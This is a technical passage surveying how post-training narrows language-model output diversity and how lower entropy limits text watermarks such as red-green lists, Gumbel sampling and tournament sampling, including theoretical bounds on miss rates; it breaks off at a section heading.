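Yang and colleagues compared base and aligned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 by their branching factor, the effective number of next-token choices. They drew 50 responses per prompt at temperature 1 with a top-p of 0.9, on tasks that included exam questions, news articles, stories and strings of random characters. The base models had roughly two to five times as many effective choices as the aligned ones. At the beginning of a response the difference could be tenfold, with 12 choices for the base model and 1.2 for the aligned one.

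A two- to fivefold reduction lowers entropy by 1 to 2.3 bits per token. The fall from 12 to 1.2 lowers it from 3.6 bits to 0.26. Alignment training made more difference than the model's size, its generation or the amount of information in the prompt.

The gap between base and aligned models can also nearly vanish. On science and mathematics exam questions at a temperature of 0.6, the 70-billion-parameter base model of Llama 3 had a branching factor of 1.31 and its aligned version 1.28, or about 9% less entropy per token. The lower temperature had already removed much of the base model's randomness, and a worked solution to an exam question probably allows little variation anyway. Such text would have had little randomness for a watermark to use even before alignment.

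Alignment also doesn't account for all the narrowing within a response. The branching factor tends to fall as a response gets longer, in base models as well as aligned ones, and even when the text is a random string. Yang and colleagues replaced the start of a response with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model wrote more of its own text. In their account, any model that conditions on its own output narrows as it writes, while alignment lowers the branching factor overall and makes its early decline steeper.

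They suspect that alignment mainly teaches a model to open with words such as "Sure", which lead into predictable text that the base model could already produce. To test this, they had the Llama 3 base model write responses, with a small aligned model supplying a single word whenever the base model was unsure. The branching factor dropped quickly, and most of the supplied words came near the beginning. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because the small model supplied words exactly where the base model had the most options. Some of the drop may come from settling those choices rather than from the style of the words.

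If the hypothesis is right, the entropy is still in the model, and a different opening could recover some of it. In the earlier example of a model that opens with either "Sure" or "Well", alignment would have raised the probability of "Sure" without changing the forty choices that follow "Well".

Yang and colleagues also measured the loss at each training stage on a story-writing task. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, SFT cut the branching factor by 42% and DPO by 21%. In the 13-billion version, SFT cut it by 15% and DPO by 26%. In a third set of models, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or RLHF then lowered it to 2.17. SFT accounts for nearly nine tenths of that loss when it is measured in bits.

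The last result is a reason for caution about the 98% calculation, because preference training only took the models from 2.35 choices to 2.17, still far from a single choice. Training may have stopped well short of the optimum, or typical responses to a story prompt may have earned such similar rewards that there was little difference to amplify. The formula shows which way training pushes, but a developer has to measure how much variety is actually lost.

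### Fewer meanings per question

Outputs can lose variety in meaning as well as in tokens. Karouzos and colleagues looked mainly at meaning, using 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. On 15 tasks, they measured semantic diversity as the average distance between the embeddings, or numerical representations, of the 16 responses to a prompt. The table shows the share of the base model's semantic diversity left after each stage.

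| Line | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | 93% |

Think and Instruct ended with nearly the same diversity but lost it at different stages. Think lost almost all of it in SFT, where the training data consisted of reasoning traces from only two other models, so DPO had little left to remove. Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT model and raised diversity from 38% to 62%. The most likely reason is that its examples came from more sources, though retraining an already narrow model may have effects of its own. Fine-tuning on examples can therefore widen a model's outputs as well as narrow them, and the data seem to matter more than the method.

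RL-Zero is an odd case for the theory because it was trained without a KL penalty, which should permit the most extreme concentration, yet it kept 93% of the base model's diversity. The version rewarded for following instructions kept 99%, and the one rewarded for working code kept 88%. But much of that diversity was probably unwanted. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, RL-Zero's versions answered between 50% and 61% of the questions correctly, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. On stories, RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's diversity but wrote no better than the base model.

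After post-training, the models' responses became more alike in meaning but not in wording. Among 16 responses, the effective number of distinct ones fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, while the variety of word sequences stayed level or rose. For stories, the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

That seems to help watermarks and hurt semantic entropy, but the benefit to watermarks is uncertain because a count of distinct word sequences doesn't measure token-level entropy. A base model at a temperature of 0.6 tends to get stuck in loops, and repetitive text scores low on variety of wording even if the model had many choices at each step. Some of the rise may therefore reflect only a drop in repetition after post-training. Yang and colleagues measured the choices directly and found a loss at the token level too, though in other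 models and mostly at temperature 1.

The embeddings may exaggerate how much the responses converge in meaning. Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier that detects whether one response implies or contradicts another. By this measure, the post-trained models still wrote logically distinct stories. On PRISM, a collection of prompts about contested values, Think lost 78% of its semantic diversity, yet its responses to the same prompt still tended to contradict one another. The researchers couldn't tell whether these contradictions reflected a range of views or inconsistency. Instruct's responses became similar in both wording and position.

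On tasks with checkable answers, part of the lost diversity came from the removal of errors, and the rest was real narrowing among correct responses. Real narrowing accounted for 83% of the loss on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format. The share was between 57% and 64% for mathematics, 38% for the programming tasks in MBPP, and under 10% for those in HumanEval. The HumanEval figure is probably too low, because the correct programs' syntax trees had much the same structure, a similarity that embeddings made for ordinary text can easily miss.

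Post-training therefore does some of what its defenders say, though how much depends on the task. But wrong answers can survive the narrowing. On TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, taking the most common of 16 answers was less accurate than taking a single answer, because the models mostly gave the misconception. The base model did this too, so post-training can't have caused all of it.

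### Reasoning models and the frontier

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are narrower still. Yang and colleagues used exam questions to compare ordinary aligned Llama models with Llama models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The reasoning models had fewer choices per token at every length compared, so the length of the reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Karouzos and colleagues switched off Think's reasoning by giving it an empty chain of reasoning to start from. Accuracy fell by 18 to 32 points on most of the mathematics and programming tasks, and the diversity of the answers did not come back, though stories became slightly more varied. Evidently the narrowing is in the trained model itself, and a user can't undo it by asking for a direct answer.

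For recent commercial models, the best measurements come from problems where a program can tell one correct solution from another. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) builds such a benchmark from graph colouring, arithmetic, algebra, Python and meal-planning problems. The benchmark's main score is the chance that two correct responses use different solutions. This equals one minus the collision probability, so it measures much the same thing as collision entropy.

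All seven commercial models tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, averaged fewer than 1.5 effective solutions per problem. On the harder colouring problems, GPT-5.6 Sol was right in all 1,024 responses, but 95% of the pairs of responses to the same problem gave the same colouring. If it had spread its answers evenly over the valid colourings, about 19% of pairs would have matched. That is a collision entropy of about 0.07 bits, out of a possible 2.4. Even in 512 attempts at each Python problem, the model produced between one and four distinct solutions on average, out of several hundred.

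Nobody outside the companies has the base versions of these models, so the results can't show how much of the concentration came from post-training. Some of it came from the prompt. Eight correct responses from GPT-5.6 Sol contained almost one more distinct solution when the algebra problems no longer included hints about the order of operations.

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained the open 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with three reinforcement learning methods on five kinds of problem, and its solutions became less varied in 14 of the 15 combinations. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way, and after one of the methods only 22. They counted exact solutions to the kind of problem they had trained on, whereas the 93% for RL-Zero, which seems to clash with this result, averages a measure of general similarity over many tasks that the training never rewarded.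 Even in Olmo 3, the final reinforcement learning stage of the Instruct line removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, where a program had checked the answers during training.

Models show the same concentration when asked to make a random choice. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls, and traces this to post-training. For some requests, the favored option's logit led by more than 14 nats, which means odds of over a million to one. At a temperature of 2, the odds would still be about 1,100 to 1.

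*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested how randomly models that accept both images and text, including Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.6, choose between options. Nearly all overwhelmingly chose positive wording over phrases such as "10% failure rate", and most preferred whichever option was labelled C. But their choices between regular and irregular patterns were fairly random.

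### Defaults and lost abilities

A model that always gives the same answer to a neutral question may still be able to give others on request. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) distinguishes a model's coverage of the valid answers from its steerability, the extent to which information in the prompt can shift its probabilities. The studies above mostly measure default behavior, and a narrow default would be a much smaller loss if the model remained fully steerable.

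Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, found that training can damage both. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions in which each answer expresses one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism against collectivism. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 toward one side and tested them during training. With SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions early in the first pass through the data. As training continued, they also became worse at taking the other side when prompted to. SFT, DPO and RLHF all had this effect, and in DPO and RLHF it was stronger when the penalty for diverging from the original model was weaker.

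Dierking and colleagues then asked the models which of the two answers expressed a given view. Models that failed to follow an instruction usually got this question wrong too, so they largely failed because they couldn't recognise the view, and only rarely because they refused to state it. A little extra training on recognition alone restored much of the steerability and left the default mostly in place. This suggests developers could give a model a firm default without making it unable to do anything else. However, the training in these experiments was deliberately one-sided, and the researchers don't claim that commercial models are affected to the same degree.

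For a sampling audit, whether a model has lost a behaviour or just doesn't produce it by default matters more than the entropy of its outputs. An auditor who draws a thousand responses to a neutral prompt learns only about the default. If a behaviour no longer appears in those responses, the auditor can't tell from them whether the model would still produce it when a user asks.

### Different models, similar answers

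Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that different developers' models often give similar responses, so the outputs of several models together often lack variety too. They drew 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, at temperature 1 and a top-p of 0.9. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between responses from the same model was above 0.8, on a scale where unrelated responses score between 0.1 and 0.2. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced an identical motto for a self-help page, beginning "Empower Your Journey".

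These numbers overstate the convergence. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and a style. They found that pairs of responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. The original responses exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after the correction, but much less than the comparison with unrelated responses implied.

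The same criticism may apply to the Olmo 3 figures, which are also based on distances between embeddings. It affects them less, because Karouzos and colleagues compared each model with its own base model on the same prompts, so the shared topic is present in both models' outputs.

Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the models repeat themselves. They asked 15 recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80% of the responses compared time to a river. But people have made that comparison since Heraclitus, and without a sample of human answers, nobody can tell whether the models' answers are less varied than people's. They tried to collect human answers through crowdsourcing but gave up when they suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions.

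Jiang and colleagues could not establish why different companies' models agree, because the training data are secret. They suggest that the models may share data sources or have been trained on text that other models wrote. But on d'Aliberti and colleagues' problems, different models tended to settle on different solutions, so four responses from each of two models covered more solutions on average than eight from one model.

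### How much of the loss is due to alignment

Premise 1 holds as a strong tendency, though not as a universal rule. Where researchers have compared released assistants with the base models they were built from, under the same settings, the assistants' outputs were nearly always less varied. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that some models, on some datasets, are more varied than the human or other distribution they are supposed to match. Those models may still be less varied than their base models, but "collapse" can't be assumed for every model and task.

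The stage that narrows outputs most also varies. It is SFT in Think and the smaller OLMo 2, and DPO in the larger OLMo 2. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises a study by Liu which found that SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. The training data can be the cause at any of these stages. The same paper mentions a stock story pattern, with a character called Elias and a lighthouse, that other researchers traced to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data, which explains the repetition without reference to a penalty or reward formula.

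"Alignment" is therefore a loose name for the cause. In the Think line, SFT on reasoning traces removed 62 points of diversity out of 100, while DPO removed 4. The SFT was meant largely to make the model better at hard problems. Without any preference training, the model would have been almost as narrow. However, the two models that wrote the traces had themselves been post-trained, and some of the narrowness Think copied from them may have come from that training.

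## How a text watermark uses entropy, and the limit on any watermark

Post-training usually leaves a model with fewer choices per token. How much this hurts a watermark depends on how the watermark uses those choices. In most current schemes, a secret key and the last few tokens seed a pseudo-random number generator, whose output influences which token comes next. Anyone with the key can recompute the numbers from the text, without the model or the prompt, and test whether the tokens agree with them more often than expected by chance.

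According to *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), Google marks Gemini's output with SynthID-Text, OpenAI uses a scheme called textGrain, and Meta has released TextSeal. These schemes build on a few older ideas, each of which depends on a different measure of entropy.

### The red-green list

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a watermark that divides the vocabulary before every token. The previous token seeds a random number generator, which puts a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary on a green list and the rest on a red list. In the strict version, the model may choose only green tokens. If $\gamma$ is one half, a person writing without the key would pick green about half the time, so sixteen green tokens out of sixteen are already strong evidence of the watermark. But the strict rule stops the model from writing "Obama"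 after "Barack" whenever "Obama" is red.

The soft version adds a constant $\delta$ to the logits of the green tokens. If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely and only one of them is green, a boost of $\delta=2$ raises the green one to 88%. If one token already has nearly all the probability, the boost hardly matters. The detector counts the green tokens $G$ among the $T$ tokens of the text and computes

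$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}},$$

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what unmarked text would give. A threshold of $z=4$ has a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000.

The strength of this watermark depends on what Kirchenbauer and colleagues call spike entropy:

$$S_c(p)=\sum_i\frac{p_i}{1+c\,p_i}.$$

The constant $c$ depends on $\gamma$ and $\delta$, and is 0.76 when $\gamma=\tfrac12$ and $\delta=2$. For small $c$ the sum is roughly $1-c\sum_i p_i^2$, so spike entropy is closely related to collision entropy. With these settings, the expected share of green tokens is provably at least 0.88 times the average spike entropy. If the next token is certain, this bound is exactly 50%, the same as the expected share in unmarked text. For an even choice between two tokens, the bound is 64%, and the actual expected share, calculated over the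 possible colourings, is 69%. For a choice between a 95% token and a 5% token, the actual share is only 57%.

They tested the scheme on OPT-1.3B, a base model, with 200-token continuations of news text. The average spike entropy was 0.81, for which the theorem guarantees at least 142 green tokens. The texts had 159.5 on average, well above the detection threshold of about 128, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. Of the 500 texts, it caught all 375 that were outside the lowest quarter by spike entropy. The texts it missed typically contained passages that the model had memorised, which left little choice of next token.

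The boost also distorts the model's probabilities. In the 95/5 case, it raises the rarer token's probability from 5% to almost 10%, averaged over all colourings. The next two schemes are distortion-free, meaning that each token's probability, averaged over keys, is the same as it would be without the watermark.

### The Gumbel scheme

Scott Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner devised a scheme named after the Gumbel distribution. The generator gives every token $v$ a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1, and the model writes the token with the largest value of $R_v^{1/p_v}$, where $p_v$ is the token's probability. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 60%, "grey" 30% and "damp" 10%, and the generator gives them 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7. The three values are 0.31, 0.48 and 0.03, so the model writes "grey".

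Sander and colleagues describe the choice as a race. Each token runs a random distance $-\ln R_v$ at speed $p_v$, and the first to finish wins. Because the distances are exponentially distributed, each token wins with probability exactly $p_v$, so the scheme causes no distortion.

The detector looks up the number $R$ for each token in the text and adds up the scores $-\ln(1-R)$. In unmarked text, $R$ is independent of the choice of token, and each score has mean 1 and variance 1. In marked text, tokens with a high $R$ were more likely to be chosen, so the average score is higher.

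How much higher follows from the race. The speeds add up to one, so the winning time $\tau$ has an exponential distribution with mean 1, whichever token wins. If the winner has probability $p$, it has covered the distance $p\tau$, and its number is $R=e^{-p\tau}$. This has the same distribution as $U^p$, where $U$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The expected score of that token is therefore

$$\int_0^1-\ln(1-u^p)\,du=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k(kp+1)}=H_{1/p}.$$

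Here $H_n=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$ is the harmonic number, which the sum extends to values of $n$ that aren't whole. Averaging over the possible tokens and subtracting the 1 that unmarked text would score gives the expected excess per token:

$$e=\sum_i p_iH_{1/p_i}-1.$$

A token with probability 1 has an average score of $H_1=1$ and no excess. An even two-way choice averages $H_2=1.5$, an excess of 0.5. In a 95/5 choice, the common token averages 1.03 and the rare one $H_{20}\approx3.6$. Weighted by their probabilities, these give an excess of about 0.16.

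Over $n$ tokens the excess adds up to $ne$, while the standard deviation for unmarked text grows only as $\sqrt n$. The average marked text is therefore four standard deviations above unmarked text when $n=16/e^2$. This takes 64 tokens if every choice is even, and about 610 if every choice is 95/5. (The sum has a longer upper tail than a normal distribution, so at 64 tokens this threshold has a false positive rate of about 2 in 10,000.)

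The excess is always between 0.64 and 1 times the token's Shannon entropy in nats. The amount of text needed to detect the watermark is therefore roughly proportional to the inverse square of the entropy, so halving the entropy per token means about four times as much text is needed. For the models whose effective choices per token on stories fell from 4.05 to 2.17, detection would take about three times as many tokens.

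### Tournament sampling

SynthID-Text embeds its watermark by making candidate tokens compete. In the basic version, it draws several candidates from the model's usual distribution, possibly with repeats, and pairs them off. For each round, the key determines a random bit for every token in the vocabulary. A candidate with a 1 beats a candidate with a 0, a coin flip settles ties, and the winners meet in the next round with new bits. The final winner becomes the next token. The detector recomputes the bits of each token in the text and averages them over all rounds, which gives one half for unmarked text.

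Whether a match leaves any trace depends on whether the two candidates differ. They are identical with probability $C=\sum_i p_i^2$, the collision probability, and the winner's bit is then 1 half the time. If they differ, the winner's bit is 1 unless both have a 0, which makes it 1 three quarters of the time. After one round, the winner's expected bit is

$$\tfrac12C+\tfrac34(1-C)=\tfrac12+\tfrac14(1-C).$$

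This is 0.625 for an even choice and 0.524 for a 95/5 choice. The same formula applies to later rounds, with $C$ replaced by the collision probability of the remaining candidates. That probability tends to rise because earlier rounds have already made some tokens more likely, so each round usually adds less than the one before.

The table shows how many tokens each scheme needs for the average marked text to score four standard deviations above unmarked text, if every token is the same two-way choice.

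| Scheme | Entropy measure | 50/50 | 95/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green list, $\delta=2$ | Spike entropy | 110 | 860 |
| Gumbel | Shannon entropy (approximately) | 64 | 610 |
| Tournament, one round | Collision probability | 256 | 7,100 |
| Tournament, four rounds | Collision probability in each round | 91 | 1,900 |

More rounds narrow the gap further, and Sander and colleagues tested SynthID-Text with up to 30. The red-green list does well on uneven choices partly because it distorts their probabilities.

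The measures can rank texts differently by how easy they are to mark. Suppose one token has a probability of 90% and forty others have 0.25% each. The Shannon entropy is 1 bit, the same as for an even two-way choice. The Gumbel scheme's average excess is 24% higher than for the even choice, because a token with a probability of 0.25% scores about 6.6 when it appears. But the first round of a tournament has a 62% lower excess, because two candidates are identical 81% of the time, and the red-green list's excess is 29% lower. If post-training gives a model one dominant token at each step and leaves many unlikely alternatives, Shannon entropy alone will understate the damage to a tournament with few rounds.

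Repetition further reduces the number of tokens a detector can use. When a phrase recurs, the same preceding tokens produce the same random numbers, and counting them twice could make repetitive human writing look watermarked. Detectors therefore score each combination of token and preceding tokens only once. Sander and colleagues let reasoning models write up to 2,048 tokens and seeded the random number generator with three preceding tokens. In the resulting traces, 16% of positions for general questions and 34% for programming problems repeated an earlier seed.

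### How much evidence one token can give

These figures depend on each scheme's rule and score, so a better scheme might need less text. But Sander and colleagues show that no distortion-free scheme can extract more evidence from a token, on average, than the entropy that the key removes from it. They measure evidence as a KL divergence, which here is the average log ratio of the probability of seeing this token with this key in marked text to the same probability in unmarked text.

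The bound follows from a standard identity in information theory. The token and the key are independent in unmarked text but dependent in marked text. The KL divergence between the two cases is the mutual information of token and key, which equals the token's entropy when the key is unknown minus its entropy when the key is known. The detector computes its score from the token and the key, so the score can't contain more information than they do.

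In the Gumbel scheme, the key fully determines each token, so it uses all of the token's entropy. A choice between two equally likely tokens then gives at most 1 bit of evidence, and a 95/5 choice gives at most 0.29 bits. Some newer schemes use less of the entropy so that a model with a fixed key can still vary its answers. OpenAI's textGrain sets a budget, the fraction of each token's entropy that the key may use. With a budget of one half, a post-trained model with 0.2 bits of entropy per token can provide at most 0.1 bits of evidence per token.

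### A floor under the miss rate

An average doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any particular text. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, work out the best possible miss rate, the share of marked texts that a detector fails to flag. Let $Q(x)$ be the probability that the model gives response $x$ to a certain prompt. Suppose that the scheme leaves these probabilities unchanged, and that its false positive rate is at most $\alpha$ for any text that a person might write. Then

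$$\text{miss rate}\ \ge\ \sum_x\max\bigl(Q(x)-\alpha,\,0\bigr).$$

A person might write exactly the response $x$, so the detector must not flag $x$ for more than a share $\alpha$ of all keys. The probability that the model writes $x$ and the detector flags it is therefore at most $\alpha$. It is also at most $Q(x)$, the probability that the model writes $x$. Summing the smaller of these two bounds over all responses shows that the detector catches at most a share $\sum_x\min(Q(x),\alpha)$ of the marked texts.

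The two invented distributions from earlier both have 21 bits of Shannon entropy but different floors at $\alpha=0.001$. In A, about two million responses are equally likely. Each has a probability far below $\alpha$, so the floor is zero. In B, one response has half the probability and about a trillion others share the rest. The common response contributes $0.5-0.001$ to the floor and the rare ones contribute nothing, so even the best watermark misses 49.9% of the model's replies. Adding rare responses to B would raise its Shannon entropy but leave the floor at 49.9%.

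A guarantee therefore depends on min-entropy. The floor is zero only if no response has a probability above $\alpha$, which requires a min-entropy of at least $\log_2(1/\alpha)$, or about 10 bits for a false positive rate of one in a thousand. A stricter rate requires more bits. At one in ten million, even A's 21 bits are too few, and its floor is 79%.

Min-entropy determines whether a guarantee is possible, but it doesn't measure how badly detection fails. A model with only four equally likely responses has a min-entropy of 2 bits, twice that of B, but the floor on its miss rate is 99.6%. This is because every reply is common, whereas half of B's replies are rare enough to mark.

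He and colleagues also give a method that reaches the floor. For B, it assigns each response a separate share of the possible keys. The common response gets 0.1% of the keys, the most that the false positive rate allows, and the rare responses together get 50%. The remaining 49.9% also produce the common response, but the detector never flags anything under those keys. It therefore detects every rare response but misses nearly all the common ones.

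The result shows what is possible in principle for whole responses. To divide the keys this way, the developer would need the probability of every possible response before the model wrote a word, and a long reply has far too many possibilities to list. The detector generally needs the model's probabilities too. He et al. can make the detector independent of the model, but the distribution of keys must then depend on the model, whereas existing schemes typically use a fixed uniform distribution. The lower bound has none of these restrictions and applies to every distortion-free watermark, including those that companies use now.

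A scheme that distorts the model's distribution can get below the floor, but by no more than the amount of distortion. This can be measured as total variation distance, which is roughly the share of probability that the scheme moves from some responses to others. A distortion of 10% therefore lowers the floor by at most ten percentage points. To bring B's floor down to 1%, the developer would have to move 48.9% of all probability away from the common reply, which amounts to making the model answer differently.

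Huang, Zhu and colleagues had earlier derived the same floor in *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking* (2023). They also showed that if the rule for flagging texts cannot depend on the model, the miss rate can rise by up to 37 percentage points ($1/e$) above the floor. This penalty shrinks quickly as min-entropy increases. If no response has a probability above $\kappa$, the penalty is at most about $(1-\alpha)^{1/\kappa}$. With $\alpha=0.001$, this bound is 36% at 10 bits of min-entropy and 0.03% at 13 bits. For A it is practically zero. A few bits above the minimum therefore make a guarantee possible for a detector that has only the key and the text.

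### How many tokens an ideal watermark needs

The floor can also be calculated for text made up of independent choices. Ten even choices give 1,024 equally likely texts, each with a probability just under one in a thousand, so an ideal watermark can catch them all at $\alpha=0.001$. When each choice is split 95/5, ten bits of evidence take about 35 tokens on average. But 17% of texts of that length contain only the common token, and another 31% contain the rare one just once. These texts are too probable to mark reliably, so the floor is 44%. It falls to 0.5% at 100 tokens and to zero at 135.

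The Gumbel scheme with its usual score is far from this limit. At the same false positive rate, the average score of marked texts reaches the detection threshold after about 50 even choices or 400 uneven ones, and at those lengths the detector still misses roughly half of marked texts.

Huang and colleagues proved how the ideal length grows as entropy falls. If $h$ is the entropy per token, the number of independent tokens needed for a false positive rate of $\alpha$ and a miss rate of $\beta$ is, up to a constant factor,

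$$\frac{\ln(1/h)}{h}\left(\ln\frac1\alpha+\ln\frac1\beta\right).$$

They give the rate for earlier schemes as $1/h^2$. If entropy falls from 0.2 to 0.02 nats per token, $1/h^2$ grows a hundredfold and $\ln(1/h)/h$ about 24-fold. The logarithm appears because a low-entropy token is nearly always the expected one, and a text has to be long enough to contain at least a few unexpected ones. Real tokens aren't independent, so the rate shows roughly how the required length grows as entropy falls, but a developer couldn't use it to predict the length required for a particular model.

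They also compared the schemes on Llama 2 7B Chat at several temperatures, with a false positive rate of 2%. The table gives the average number of tokens needed to detect the watermark.

| Scheme | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green list | 65 | 63 | 77 | 136 |
| Gumbel | impossible | 890 | 190 | 93 |
| Christ and colleagues' scheme | impossible | over half missed | over half missed | 386 |
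| Huang and colleagues' scheme | impossible | 60.5 | 24 | 15 |

The distortion-free schemes all get worse as the temperature falls, and at zero they have no randomness to use. The red-green list works even at zero because it changes the logits and so can change which token is most likely. It presumably does better at low temperatures because dividing the logits by a number below one magnifies the boost. Huang and colleagues' scheme needs far less text than the others, but its detector has access to the model and the prompt. A newspaper or school checking a text would normally have neither, so the last row is closer to a bound than to what a public watermark could achieve.

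The difference between $1/h^2$ and the ideal rate comes partly from how the detector combines its scores. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, analyse long texts in which the most likely token has a probability of $1-\Delta$, with $\Delta$ close to zero. Adding up the scores requires about $1/\Delta^2$ tokens in an unedited text, while the best possible test for the Gumbel scheme requires only about $1/\Delta$. In a 95/5 text, most of the evidence is in the rare tokens, which score 3.6 on average. A sum mixes these few high scores with many ordinary ones, but a better test can look for an unusual number of extreme scores.

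The basic form of textGrain can't be improved in this way. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that it needs about $1/\Delta^2$ tokens whatever test the detector uses, because it chooses among a fixed number of columns of random numbers at each token. More columns make detection easier, though not for a detector that simply adds up the scores. The entropy budget isn't the cause, since they construct a randomised version of the Gumbel scheme that removes the same amount of entropy and remains detectable where textGrain doesn't. When entropy is low, then, two watermarks can use the same amount of entropy and need very different lengths of text. OpenAI's deployed settings may differ from the ones they analyse, so their result doesn't show how well OpenAI's watermark works in practice.

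### Guarantees for a single response

The floor is an average over all the replies the model might give to a prompt. Users and detectors usually deal with a single reply, and the guarantee from Christ and colleagues depends on that reply's empirical entropy.

Their scheme turns tokens into strings of bits and lets the model write normally at first, keeping a running total of the surprise. Once the total passes a threshold, it uses the text written so far as the seed for the rest of the reply. For every later bit, the key and the seed give a number $u$ between 0 and 1, and the model writes a 1 if $u$ is below the probability of a 1. The detector looks for a stretch of text in which the bits and the numbers agree more closely than chance would explain.

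Waiting for enough surprise ensures that the same seed almost never repeats. Nobody without the key can then feasibly distinguish the marked model from the original, even by sending it many carefully chosen prompts. Christ and colleagues argue that some such condition is unavoidable, because if a model has only one possible response to a prompt, any change to that response would be noticeable.

In the earlier example of a model that opens with either "Sure" or "Well", the "Sure" reply has 1 bit of surprise in total, so with a threshold of, say, 20 bits, the model would finish it without starting to mark. A "Well" reply would pass the threshold halfway through and have about 20 bits left for the watermark. The seed uses up the first part of the model's randomness, which leaves too little for the watermark when entropy is low. This probably explains why the scheme needed 386 tokens at a temperature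 of 1 in the comparison above and missed most texts at 0.7. If post-training mainly makes "Sure" more common, as Yang and colleagues suspect, more replies will end before marking begins.

### Watermarks designed for low entropy

Other researchers accept that most tokens have little entropy and look for the best way to use it. *Optimized Couplings for Watermarking Large Language Models* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) first analyses a single token that is marked or unmarked with equal probability. If the key takes $k$ equally likely values and the scheme causes no distortion, a detector that sees this token can be right at most $1-\tfrac{1}{2k}$ of the time. For a one-bit key ($k=2$), this limit is 75%, and it is reached when the token is an even choice between two options. If the token is certain, the detector can only guess, so it is right 50% of the time. Small gains above 50% still help,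 because they compound over many tokens.

The detector usually doesn't have the model's probabilities, so a designer has to choose a score that works for many distributions. In the paper on SimplexWater and HeavyWater, Tsur and colleagues treat this as a worst-case problem. They consider all next-token distributions in which no token has a probability above a limit $\lambda$, which is the same as setting a minimum token-level min-entropy. They look for the score that gives the largest gap between marked and unmarked text for the least favourable of these distributions. They set $\lambda$ at one half or more because the top token nearly always has at least that probability in routine tasks.

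SimplexWater is their answer for scores of 0 or 1. Each token in the vocabulary has a string of zeros and ones, and the random number for the current step selects one position in all the strings. If two candidate tokens have the same digit in that position, the choice between them gives the detector no evidence of a watermark, so the strings should differ in as many positions as possible. Tsur and colleagues show that this is the same problem as designing an error-correcting code, where strings must differ enough for a receiver to tell them apart despite errors. They use a known solution, the simplex code, in which any two strings differ in just over half of their positions. A random red-green split achieves this only on average, so some pairs of tokens share a colour more often than others.

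When each choice is an even split between two tokens, SimplexWater would need about 64 tokens to reach four standard deviations, the same as the Gumbel scheme. With a 95/5 split, it would need about 1,600, compared with 610 for the Gumbel scheme, because a rare token can never score more than 1 in SimplexWater, however informative it is.

HeavyWater removes that limit. It draws the scores at random from a continuous distribution before any text is written. The Gumbel scheme is the special case that uses the Gumbel distribution. Tsur and colleagues prove that when entropy is low, detection depends on the distribution's tail, which determines how often very large scores occur. They therefore use a distribution with a heavier tail. In their benchmarks, HeavyWater's watermark was easier to detect than the Gumbel scheme's at the same distortion.

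Both watermarks solve an optimisation problem at every token to find the new probabilities. They move probability toward high-scoring tokens while keeping each token's average probability over the random numbers the same. A developer who wants a stronger signal can relax this constraint and make high-scoring tokens even more likely, but this introduces some distortion.

Detectors can also adjust for low entropy. Sander and colleagues estimate each token's entropy with a language model, which doesn't have to be the one that wrote the text, and give less weight to low-entropy tokens. This improved detection for every scheme they tried. Because the weights don't depend on the key, a poor entropy estimate weakens the test but doesn't make false positives more common.

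## Detecting text from post-trained models, with and without a watermark

A watermark in the choice of words weakens as entropy falls, and post-training usually lowers entropy, so an assistant should be harder to watermark than its base model. Few researchers have tested this by comparing the same model before and after post-training. Some detectors need no watermark key and instead look for statistical patterns typical of language models, which post-training may make easier to spot.

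### One watermark, before and after training

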